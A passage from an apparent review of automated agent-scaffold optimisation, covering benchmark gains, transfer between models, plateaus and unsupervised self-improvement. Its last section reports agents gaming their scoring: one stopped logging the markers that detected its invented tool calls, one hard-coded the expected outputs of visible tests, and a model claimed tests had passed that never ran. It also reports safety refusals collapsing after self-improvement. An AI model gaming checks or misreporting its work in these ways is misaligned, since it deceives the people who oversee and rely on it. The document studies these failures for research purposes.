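| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 (+2.6) | 25.6 (+5.8) | 61.0 (+3.6) |

Mid-ability models gained most because they had many failures left to fix and could follow enough of the advice to fix some of them. The strongest models had fewer failures to fix, while the weakest, which had the most, often didn't use the advice. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. In one case, the software didn't recognise Qwen3-32B's loading request because it was inside a longer command. When the models did load a skill, Qwen3-32B followed the instructions 14% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%.

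Weak models also followed a skill less closely as they worked. Lin and colleagues had a model score each agent's adherence to its skill from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end, GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.67 to 0.43, and Opus 4.6's only from 0.89 to 0.80.

The pattern is inconsistent. Qwen3-235B gained more than any other model on SWE-bench Verified but less than any other on SkillsBench, where it loaded skills reliably but followed them only 35% of the time. Taking the best of three results also exaggerates every gain somewhat. The editable parts were skills, prompts and memories, which a model can ignore, whereas code takes effect regardless. That may be why the fairly weak Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained so much in *Self-Harness*.

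*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of proposer matters far more. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve a minimal scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The original scaffold scored 29.7 on 448 separate tasks, and all nine models improved on it, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 46.3, Claude Opus 4.8 to 45.8 and the weakest proposer, Gemma-4-31B, to 35.9. A combination of scaffolds that people had designed for each type of task scored 47.5.

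The two studies gave their proposers different jobs. Evo-Bench's original scaffold had a command shell but no dedicated web search tool, which the proposers could write. Search tasks account for about four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. On office tasks, the nine proposers' results ranged only from a 0.6-point loss to a 3.3-point gain, a spread close to the one Lin and colleagues found. A strong proposer seems to matter most when the scaffold lacks a substantial piece of software.

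Evo-Bench's ranking may also favour some of the models. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks where scaffold quality affected the results, which they judged using 12 scaffolds from four models. Three of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, then took the first three places, and the fourth wasn't ranked. Each proposer had only one run. Price may matter more than small differences in rank, since a run cost over $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which still gained 9.4 points.

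### Changing the model inside the scaffold

A finished scaffold usually keeps part of its gain when a different model runs in it. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek to evolve a scaffold that raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 4.9 points with that model, 3.4 with MiniMax-2.5 and just over 2 with GLM-5.2. Xia and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to evolve one that raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.1 points, but the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 3.4, or about three tasks. Their test reused the tasks from the search, so it measured transfer to another model but not to new tasks.

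A scaffold that works well for one model can work less well for another. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the unrestricted rewrite helped the stronger Gemini 4 Argon less than the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, Argon solved 12 tasks and Flash solved 17. They attribute this to Argon's longer reasoning, which adds to the text that builds up over 28 turns. They also cite a wider comparison in which changing the model often reversed the scaffolds' ranking, because models differ in how they format tool requests, follow prohibitions and determine when to stop.

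Huang and colleagues report a much larger loss. Qwen3.7-Max evolved a scaffold for GLM-5.2 that raised its score on search tasks from 18.0 to 38.3 but cut its score on general agent tasks from 73.4 to 46.9, a drop of 17 tasks out of 64. GLM-5.2's overall score still rose from 38.0 to 42.7, so an acceptance gate that checked only that number would have accepted the change. When Qwen3.7-Max evolved a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general score rose from 48.4 to 59.4. The two searches were separate and produced different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the executor.

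Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping a shared core of changes that help, or at least don't harm, every model a developer uses, with a small add-on for behaviour specific to each model. Their experiment didn't test this arrangement.

### Optimising again

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested what happens when a developer optimises an agent, adds new tasks and optimises it again. All three work at RELAI.ai, which developed one of the methods they compared (RELAI-VCL), so they have a commercial interest in the result.

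Each method first had 200 runs to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then tested each resulting agent on those tasks plus 10 new ones. Each method then had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22. The table gives pass rates in per cent, with two attempts per task.

| Method | First 12 tasks | All 22, before second search | All 22, after second search | Lifelong average |
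|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 66.0 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 76.4 |

The lifelong average is the mean of the other three columns. GEPA and Meta-Harness have similar averages but failed at different points. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first search, mostly with lessons about particular tasks, and the agent then did worse on the larger set than with no optimisation. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as better handling of malformed tool requests, which helped with the new tasks.

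The middle column includes the 12 tasks from the first search, so it understates how well Meta-Harness transferred. On the 10 new tasks alone, the scores work out at 70% for Meta-Harness, 65% for RELAI-VCL, 50% for the unoptimised agent and 35% for GEPA. RELAI-VCL led on the larger set because it did better on the old tasks.

In the second search, every candidate Meta-Harness produced did worse than its existing scaffold, and its score fell by nine points. Keeping the old scaffold unless a new one beat it would have avoided the fall. RELAI-VCL goes further and rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues think this rule explains why its gains accumulated. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in what they can edit, and GEPA could change only the prompt. The changes in score were also small. After the second search, RELAI-VCL succeeded on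 two more of 44 attempts, and Meta-Harness on four fewer.

Evidence from researchers with no stake in RELAI-VCL is mixed. Huang and colleagues report that several proposers in Evo-Bench found good designs early and then damaged them. They infer this partly because validation scores during the search were higher than the final scores. But the two sets come from different tasks, so overfitting could also explain the gap. When they gave two of the proposers longer runs, the final scores rose. Wu and colleagues, who check each change before keeping it, saw fairly steady improvement from one generation to the next.

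Updates made by people can also break working scaffolds. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of dozens of releases of human-maintained scaffolds, which held the model fixed and found that updates often brought no progress or made the agent worse at earlier tasks. A proposer is unlikely to prevent this just by predicting which tasks an edit will break, since the one in *Agentic Harness Engineering* predicted few of the tasks that its edits broke. Protecting old abilities therefore requires rerunning old tasks after each change, and the number of those tasks grows with every round.

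## Why does improvement level off?

A search can stop raising the score while many tasks remain unsolved. The model may be unable to solve them with any scaffold, the search may have stopped finding better scaffolds, or the benchmark may not allow a higher score. The score looks much the same in each case, so finding the cause starts with examining the remaining failures.

### Failures that a scaffold can remove

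Tian and colleagues classified the failures in their travel-planning searches, which had raised the held-out scores of both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions over many steps, then submits a plan for several days. A program scores the plan from 0 to 1, and a plan that scores at least 0.5 counts as good. Every other attempt gets the first failure label in the table that fits it. The figures are percentages of attempts on the search tasks.

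| Outcome | 4B before | 4B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 14 | 32 | 27 | 41 |
| Mostly unsupported claims | 9 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Blocked by the scaffold | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stuck in a loop or out of steps | 64 | 37 | 39 | 17 |
| Poor plan with none of these faults | 10 | 28 | 27 | 25 |

For the 4B model, loops fell by 27 points, while good plans and poor plans each rose by 18. Many attempts that would have ended in a loop now ended in a poor plan. An attempt counts as a poor plan only if no other label fits, so the model was probably already planning poorly in some of the attempts labelled as loops. The rise in poor plans therefore doesn't mean that its planning got worse.

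A plan that the agent never delivers scores zero, so the average score S is exactly the delivery rate r times the average quality q of the delivered plans:

$$S = r\,q$$

On the search tasks, the 4B model originally delivered 59% of its plans, with an average quality of 0.266. A scaffold that only gets more plans delivered, without making them better, can't raise the score above 0.266 even if it delivers all of them. The actual score rose from 0.156 to 0.292, and the change splits into two parts:

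$$\Delta S = q\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta q$$

where r′ is the new delivery rate, 88%. More frequent delivery contributed 0.077 and higher average quality 0.058. Even the second part mostly reflects which tasks the agent now finishes. On search tasks that the model could finish both with the full scaffold and with none, plans improved by only 0.011.

The 9B model already delivered 97% of its plans, so its gain had to come from plan quality, which rose from 0.309 to 0.392. It also looped far less often. Looping evidently lowers the quality of plans as well as preventing their delivery, so failures of process and failures of planning overlap.

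The same loop had a similar effect on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks. On 117 unseen tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.256 to 0.344 because it answered 77% of tasks instead of 49%. The share of its answers that were right didn't improve (47% before and 44% after).

### What the proposer couldn't see

Removing parts of the finished travel scaffolds showed which parts affected the scores. For the 9B model, the held-out score fell by 0.076 without a file of lessons from earlier attempts. It fell by 0.145 without the ledger, a running record of what the agent has found, though removing the ledger also disabled two controls that rely on it. Removing the check before submission, the mid-task checkpoint or the rules that block certain actions made no measurable difference.

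For the 4B model, the lessons file contributed 0.120 and three tools created by the proposer contributed 0.090. One tool sorts flights by time, and another checks whether a plan is complete. The check before submission did matter for this model, since held-out delivery fell from 88% to 73% without it.

The report that the proposer read after each round opened with statistics on the submission check and the checkpoint, which mostly made little difference. Counts of the failure types came later, and there was no tally of which travel requirements the delivered plans had broken. The proposer had no tools, so it couldn't investigate further. About 25% of the 9B agent's answers contained several competing drafts of the plan. This fault was missing from the report, and its rate was the same after the search.

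Tian and colleagues conclude that the ceiling comes from the evidence available to this loop, not from scaffold search in general. That fits the earlier finding that Meta-Harness worked far better when its proposer could read full traces. But in the one direct test, a later search with Gemma 4 12B, the report began with the planning failures and the held-out score rose by only 0.012, well within the noise.

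### Training the model instead

If scaffold edits leave poor planning in place, training might fix it. Tian and colleagues selected up to three of the models' own best attempts at each search task in the improved scaffold, then fine-tuned each model on them using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives held-out scores, where differences below about 0.035 are too small to distinguish from noise.

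| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold | Training, original scaffold | Training, improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

Scaffold search and training each produced about the same gain on their own. Combining them helped the 4B model further but not the 9B model. With the original scaffold, training cut the 9B model's poor plans from 28% of held-out attempts to 5%, which the scaffold search had failed to do. Training mainly made the 4B model more consistent at delivering a plan.

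As a control, they trained a placebo version of the 9B model on the same attempts, but with the model's outputs shuffled so that each answered the wrong input. The placebo's held-out score was 0.152, compared with 0.379 for the untrained model and 0.426 for the properly trained one, so the content of the examples matters. But placebo training also teaches the model to give irrelevant responses, which makes the untrained model the fairer baseline. The gain over that baseline was 0.047 in this test, much smaller than the 0.131 in the table, so the size of the training effect is less certain than its direction.

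Training also couldn't replace every scaffold change, because it can teach a model habits from examples but can't supply information missing from the model's input. On WebArena-Lite, most of the gain came from one edit that kept the last two web pages in the input instead of one. Models trained on attempts made with both pages did no better than the untrained model when given only one.

### Models that gained nothing

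In the same study, three small models from other families gained nothing measurable from five rounds of scaffold search. The plans they delivered at the start scored only 0.13 to 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.27 or more for the models that gained. After the search, MiniCPM5-2B delivered 71% of its plans, up from 61%, but their average quality fell from 0.173 to 0.156, so its score barely moved. Spark-X2.5-4B made fewer unsupported claims, but the attempts that had ended in them now produced poor plans. Ministral-3-8B rarely looped or ran into the scaffold's blocks, so the scaffold had little to repair.

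Gemma 4 12B, by contrast, already delivered 98% of its plans, and its most common failure was poor planning. Training on its attempts didn't produce a clear held-out gain either.

Based on these results, Tian and colleagues recommend changing the scaffold when an agent loops or fails to deliver, and training the model when the agent delivers poor work. This rule is sensible, but they derived its thresholds from the same nine searches it explains. The Gemma result also shows that training may not help even when the diagnosis is poor planning.

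### Why gains have to shrink

There is also a general reason for gains to shrink, whatever the task. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, start from the fact that most scores have a maximum. Let V₀ be the starting quality, B the highest quality possible, and ηₜ the expected gain in round t. Quality after T rounds is at least V₀ plus all the gains so far, and it can't exceed B. Therefore

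$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

for any number of rounds. If every round brings some gain, the gains must eventually approach zero, since a fixed minimum gain in every round would add up to more than any limit. Unlike the c/(c + d) limit on repeated self-critique, this bound requires no estimate of how often revision helps or harms.

If no round lowers the score, an agent that starts at 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1 can have at most eight rounds that each add 0.05. But this bound doesn't determine when those rounds occur. Progress could stop for fifty rounds and then resume, so a plateau doesn't prove that the agent has reached its limit.

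Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add two assumptions to apply the argument to a frozen model. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes the agent can make. For example, an agent might write a script that isolates a failing test, then reuse it to check patches it couldn't check before. The second is that the model's weights set some final ceiling for every scaffold the model can construct. If both hold, a frozen model can keep finding new kinds of improvement for a while, but only up to that ceiling.

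A proof-checking program verified the core algebra, but the two assumptions are still hypotheses. The researchers haven't tested the first, and the second covers only scaffolds that the model can build for itself. When a stronger model writes the scaffold, the weaker model's weights may not limit the score. For instance, the ALFWorld program that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote never called the small model it was meant to help.

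### Do more workers raise the ceiling?

According to a theorem in the same paper, running several agents, or workers, and keeping the best answer has the same ceiling as the best single worker. The theorem defines the ceiling as the highest quality reached on any one task. Benchmarks report an average over tasks, and a group can have a higher average than its best worker. For example, if one worker solves tasks 1 and 2 and another solves tasks 2 and 3, a perfect selector gets all three. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out higher benchmark scores from combining scaffolds.

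Selection requires a way to recognise the right answer. Without one, the workers can vote, but this works only when most of them are right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using two Claude models (Sonnet and Haiku 4.5) and three kinds of feedback between rounds. They ran each combination five times, giving 30 workers that each attempted every task, for a total of 1,650 attempts. On 23 of the 55 tasks, at least half of the workers failed, and on some tasks all 30 failed.

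The figure of 23 depends partly on mixing a strong model with a weak one. A majority of the Sonnet workers failed on 8 tasks, and a majority of the Haiku workers failed on 30. In both groups, voting was about as accurate as an average worker. The workers' failures overlapped so much that voting corrected little, which matches the earlier evidence on judges with shared blind spots. All the workers used models from one company, so a more varied group might do better.

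### Levelling off in practice

Each of the 1,650 runs had up to four rounds to fix an issue. Sonnet's average gain was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 means that every target test passes. Haiku's gains were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse, and many left its score unchanged.

The shrinking gains fit the theory, but they would probably have appeared even without a ceiling on the agent's ability, because each run stopped once it solved its task and counted as zero gain from then on. The remaining tasks were also harder. A cleaner test would run every round on every task.

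The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at their own company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern, though the decline was slower. People and agents may simply edit code this way, making large changes first and polishing later. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their data show that improvement levels off but not why.

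### Three sources of error

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, divide an agent's shortfall into parts that call for different remedies. They study personal agents, which learn one user's preferences while the model stays fixed. Let R be the rate at which the agent gets things wrong. They compare the scaffold the agent actually learned with three others: an ideal one, the best one of the permitted type, and the one that best fits the feedback so far. Then

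$$R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{ideal}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{type}} - R_{\text{ideal}})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{fit}} - R_{\text{type}})}_{\text{generalisation}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of what this type of scaffold can do. Generalisation error comes from having too little feedback, and optimisation error comes from an update procedure that uses the feedback poorly.

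To measure the first part, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 everyday app tasks with preferences that a program could check. The agent nearly always followed a simple preference once it was stated in words. For example, it never ended text messages with the user's first name until it was told to, and then it always did. Preferences that required calculation or a record of past events were harder to follow. The table shows how often the agent violated them, in per cent.

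| Preference | Stated in words | Code rejects mistakes | Code supplies or corrects the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a character count to each message | 50 | 38 | 17 |
| Use the user's habitual payment card | 78 | 39 | 0 |
| Keep a running total of payments | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A loop that can edit only prompts and notes may therefore level off while a loop that edits code would keep improving. Gan and colleagues prove that such a gap exists if text can only make a model's existing behaviours more or less likely. That is a strong assumption, but the measurements don't depend on it.

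For the second part, they varied the length of the agent's notes. Violations of eight preferences fell from 77% with no notes to about 20% with ten, then rose to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150. Their explanation is that more notes cover more preferences but leave less feedback to support each one. With d preferences, L notes and n pieces of feedback, each correct with probability ½ + γ, the expected excess error is at most

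$$\frac{\max(d-L,\,0)}{d} + L\,e^{-2\gamma^2 \lfloor n/L \rfloor}$$

Suppose there are ten preferences and 400 pieces of feedback, each with an 80% chance of being correct. The bound is 0.50 with five notes, less than 0.01 with ten, and 0.55 with twenty. The curve has the right shape, but the experiment didn't test this mechanism, because the longer sets of notes reused entries from a fixed pool. They added repetition rather than claims with weaker support. The late rise may occur only because long, repetitive notes distract a model.

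In the third part, four methods had 24 interactions to learn five preferences. The agent violated 88% of the applicable preferences with no notes and 7% when told all five exactly. With ACE, the note-keeping method covered earlier, it still violated about 48% at the end, and most of the improvement came in the first six interactions. Reflexion hardly improved.

The feedback withheld details of two of the five preferences, such as the exact tag that a payment note should start with. Violating those two every time would produce a violation rate of about 40% if all five applied equally often. Much of the plateau could therefore come from missing information rather than from how the methods updated their notes. The proposer in the travel-planning searches was similarly limited by missing information.

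### When a search gets stuck

A search is at a local optimum when no small edit improves the current scaffold, even though a very different scaffold would do better. According to Shah and Kathrotia, two common causes in searches that keep only one line of versions are that early choices about structure restrict later edits and that a fix for one group of tasks breaks another. *DarwinX* cites SICA as a case where early edits biased the search and progress stalled.

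Caution can also make improvement level off. *HarnessX* (2026) describes proposers drifting towards small changes, such as rewording prompts, which are easy to make and likely to pass an acceptance gate. Larger changes, such as splitting one agent into several, rarely come from reading individual failures. A gate that rejects any edit that breaks a solved task also blocks edits that would help more tasks than they harm. Archives are one remedy, but *HarnessX* can instead keep a conflicting edit as a separate version of the scaffold and send each task to the version that has done best on similar tasks.

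In *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer the clearest evidence that the search itself can cause a plateau. They ran two Meta-Harness searches side by side and let them specialise. They dropped tasks that the best scaffolds in both branches could solve, and when one branch was clearly better at a task, only that branch kept it. Each branch also revised its proposer's instructions using its own results. At the end, the model read each new problem and chose which branch's scaffold to use.

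With Gemini 3 Flash on 200 held-out olympiad problems, the results were:

| Search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One Meta-Harness search | 46.0 |
| Two independent searches, with a choice between scaffolds | 51.0 |
| Two specialised branches, with a choice between scaffolds | 62.0 |

The branches' scaffolds scored 56.0% and 58.0% on their own, so most of the gain over a single search came from finding better scaffolds, and the rest came from choosing between them. The model never changed, so 46% wasn't its limit. However, the finished scaffolds generate and compare candidate answers, so extra computation per problem may explain some of the difference.

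The gains elsewhere were much smaller, at 1.5 points on the same problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (three tasks) and 2.4 on SWE-bench Lite. In those tests, branching used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens during the search. Dong and colleagues repeated few of their evaluations, so only the olympiad result with Gemini is large enough to be convincing.

Better evidence may also help a search that has stalled. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asks the executor where the scaffold hindered it, once before and once after telling it that it failed, and keeps only the reports that the trace supports. It also edits code and written guidance separately before merging the two. With GPT-5.4, the method raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 54% to 66% in five rounds, more than Agentic Harness Engineering achieved.

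### Telling the ceilings apart

These results point to three kinds of ceiling, and each predicts something different.

| Ceiling | What holds the score down | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated benchmark | Few solvable tasks remain, or the grader rejects correct work | Known-correct solutions fail, or much stronger models stop at the same score |
| Search | Better scaffolds exist, but the loop doesn't find them | Another search finds a better scaffold for the same model, with equal computation per task |
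| Model | No scaffold lets this model solve the remaining tasks | Very different searches stop at the same score, extra attempts don't help, and a stronger model does better in the same scaffold |

Benchmark scores can level off well below 100% because the grader rejects correct solutions. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 50 known-correct patches through the first version of their grader, it failed 23. An agent that wrote exactly those patches would have scored 54%, and no change to the scaffold or the model could have helped. Running the reference solutions through the grader first is an easy way to detect this problem.

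It is much easier to rule out a model ceiling than to establish one. Finding one better scaffold shows that the model had not reached its limit, provided that the higher score holds up on new tasks and isn't the product of selection bias. Failed searches don't establish a ceiling, however many there are, because another search might succeed. A higher score from a stronger model in the same scaffold doesn't establish one either, because the stronger model would probably score higher even if a better scaffold existed for the weaker one.

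By this standard, the cause of the travel-planning plateau is still unknown. The benchmark wasn't saturated, since training raised the 4B model's score in the same scaffold. But a better scaffold may exist, because the search used only one loop with a poorly informed proposer. The same is true for the three small models that gained nothing, since they used the same loop.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would help answer this question, but they haven't run it. It would give one frozen model four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. The model would attempt the same tasks many times with each scaffold, and its results would be measured by pass@k. The pass@k curves should level off at the same height if a richer scaffold only helps the model solve the same tasks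 sooner, but the richer scaffold's curve should level off higher if it brings new tasks within reach.

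## What goes wrong when no person checks the changes?

Rerunning old tasks can catch an edit that makes the agent fail them, but not harm that the tasks don't test for. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a new agent can join the archive without a person's approval. People still shape the outcome because they decide beforehand what the search will measure.

### What people still supply

The table compares five systems described as self-improving. In all five, people also chose the model.

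| System | What the search can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | One program that controls prompts, memory, retrieval and the order of model calls | Tasks, scoring, starting scaffolds, the proposer's instructions |
| Self-Harness | Instructions and code that take effect before a model's turn, after a tool call or before the agent stops | Tasks, scoring, starting scaffold, acceptance gate |
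| ModularRSI | Five modules, edited separately and then merged | Source tasks, the division into modules, the checks before a merge |
| DGM | The agent's own code, including its tools and workflow | Tasks, scoring, the prompt for proposals, the archive, the rule for picking parents, 80 rounds |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Tasks, scoring, the rule for picking parents, the number of rounds, a time limit per round |

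People set the permissions too. DGM and the hyperagents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the hyperagents had no general access to the internet. Both systems stopped after a set number of rounds, whether or not the score was still rising. People also had to rewrite DGM's proposal instructions to apply it to paper review.

EURISKO's user discarded its bad rules as it ran, but in the newer systems people do most of their work before the search starts. So when they choose the tasks and the scoring, they have to anticipate how a change could go wrong.

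### Why a score rewards unintended changes

A search that selects by score keeps whatever scores highest, and the score doesn't record how an edit raised it. Suppose most edits change the score by a few points, but one in a hundred happens to exploit a flaw in the tests that is worth 15. The chance that a search of 80 edits includes at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$$

and for 300 edits it is about 95%. Once such an edit appears, it will probably outrank the genuine improvements, and later versions will build on it. A rare shortcut can therefore become a likely winner without any intent to cheat. Shah and Kathrotia give the same reason for why searches amplify shortcuts, and it fits the benchmark tricks that *Harness-Delta Attribution* found.

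Zhang and colleagues, who developed DGM, found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input was very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one trace, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. They gave DGM 150 rounds to fix this, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. The scaffold logged real tool calls with special markers, and the scoring code treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of an invented call.

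One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements, such as detecting invented tool calls and removing them from the text. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two changes. It had stopped logging the markers used to detect invented calls, although its instructions said not to change them, so the scoring code found nothing to penalise. The model could still invent tool calls. The search ranked this agent first, but the researchers recognised that it hadn't solved the problem.

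The agents couldn't see the scoring functions in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when agents could see them, but give no rates. Hiding the scoring code therefore seems to reduce gaming without preventing it. Agents sometimes edit their own evaluator or records when they can, which is a good reason to deny them access to both. Here the agent had no access to the scoring code, but the scoring depended on markers that the agent's own code produced.

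### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a test score can overstate the quality of a program. Coding agents had to write 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. An outer loop keeps revising the agents' code to raise a test score, much as a scaffold search does, although these agents don't edit their own scaffolds.

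Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features in ways that the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The reference programs pass both sets, so a correct program should have no gap between them:

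$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each s is the share of tests passed. Most agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones, whichever of three search methods ran it. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

In one run, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognised visible tests and returned their expected outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The agent hadn't edited the tests, so protecting them from edits would not have prevented this.

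Most gaps between visible and hidden test scores had a more ordinary cause than deliberate cheating. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. But deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected, so the gap is better evidence that visible scores overstate quality than that agents often cheat.

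Adding harder visible tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several tasks. Zhao and colleagues think better tests help when the agent can write the required code but has had no signal that it needs to.

The SpecBench paper includes an earlier study by the same team that tested whether the agent could detect gaming through self-critique. Three models tried to speed up 43 programs for graphics processors (GPU kernels) and to improve solutions to 10 algorithm problems. For the kernels, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the two success rates widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. In some versions, the model reviewed the search history for signs of gaming and received its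 own warnings in later prompts. The table shows the percentage of runs that improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

| When the model reviewed the search | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

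The benefit from reviewing 15% of steps may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why 15% should help when 10% and 20% don't. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, but it had the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithm problems. Some of the runs counted here probably failed without gaming, since a faster kernel doesn't always make training faster. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on self-critique to stop gaming.

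### Safety behaviour that no score measured

A search can also change behaviour that its tasks don't test. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured whether agents became less safe while improving at ordinary work. In one experiment, an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. In another, AFlow used Qwen2.5-72B to improve a workflow for short programming exercises over 20 rounds. The researchers gave both agents requests for harmful code before and after these changes, and again after adding a safety instruction. The figures are percentages of requests.

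| Agent and response | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy notes, refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Strategy notes, harmful request succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow, refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow, harmful request succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

Neither search had included harmful requests, so its scores did not measure how the resulting agents handled them. The new workflow just generated three answers and combined them into one, which looked harmless, so a person reading it could easily have approved it. But Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour a more detailed answer, which may be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

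The added instructions told the first agent to treat its notes as reference material and the second to consider safety when choosing an answer. Each restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The drift is large, but each experiment covers only one model. Comparing an agent with and without its notes also can't show whether the strategies in them caused the drop in refusals or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect.

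Drift can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, although this was a single run with ten test questions at each check.

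### Unsafe versions that stay in use

A faulty version can keep running even after its failure is detected. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with small programs that checked for permission before every protected action, then had a model edit them to lower their running costs. One edited program stored the permission and checked it again only when the user's access token changed, and it passed every test.

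The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on another person's approval. If that person withdrew approval, the token stayed the same, and the edited program continued to act without permission. The original program was still correct because it checked permission every time.

They ran 48 searches with components from DGM and from OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. In 22 of them, the search was still selecting an unsafe program after 100 rounds because it relied on scores from before the rule change. All 22 archives already contained a correct program. GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor in all of these searches, and no search with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor failed this way. In a 60-round comparison, rescoring the archive under the new rule left no unsafe programs on the main tests, but separate tests that combined events in new ways still found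 three.

A related experiment with 72 searches varied which versions had to pass the new tests. The table shows how many searches ended with an unsafe program in use.

| Versions rechecked | Main tests | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version that the model edits | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version in use | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A gate that keeps the current version when no proposal passes can also leave a faulty program running. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposals failed. Returning to the original program made all 14 safe, whereas keeping the current one left them unsafe. That result is almost true by definition, since the original was known to be correct, but it shows that a gate needs a rule for what to run when every option fails.

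Their largest experiment covered four kinds of permission task over 12 rounds. When the system could roll back to any earlier version that passed the current tests, every search ended with a correct program, and average running costs still fell by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing. Running the full tests on every change from the start also produced only correct final programs, with similar savings. Returning to the last version that had passed earlier tests isn't enough, because some of those versions failed under the new rule. In a further test, a rule change made every stored program incorrect, and the system had to pause until the model wrote one that passed.

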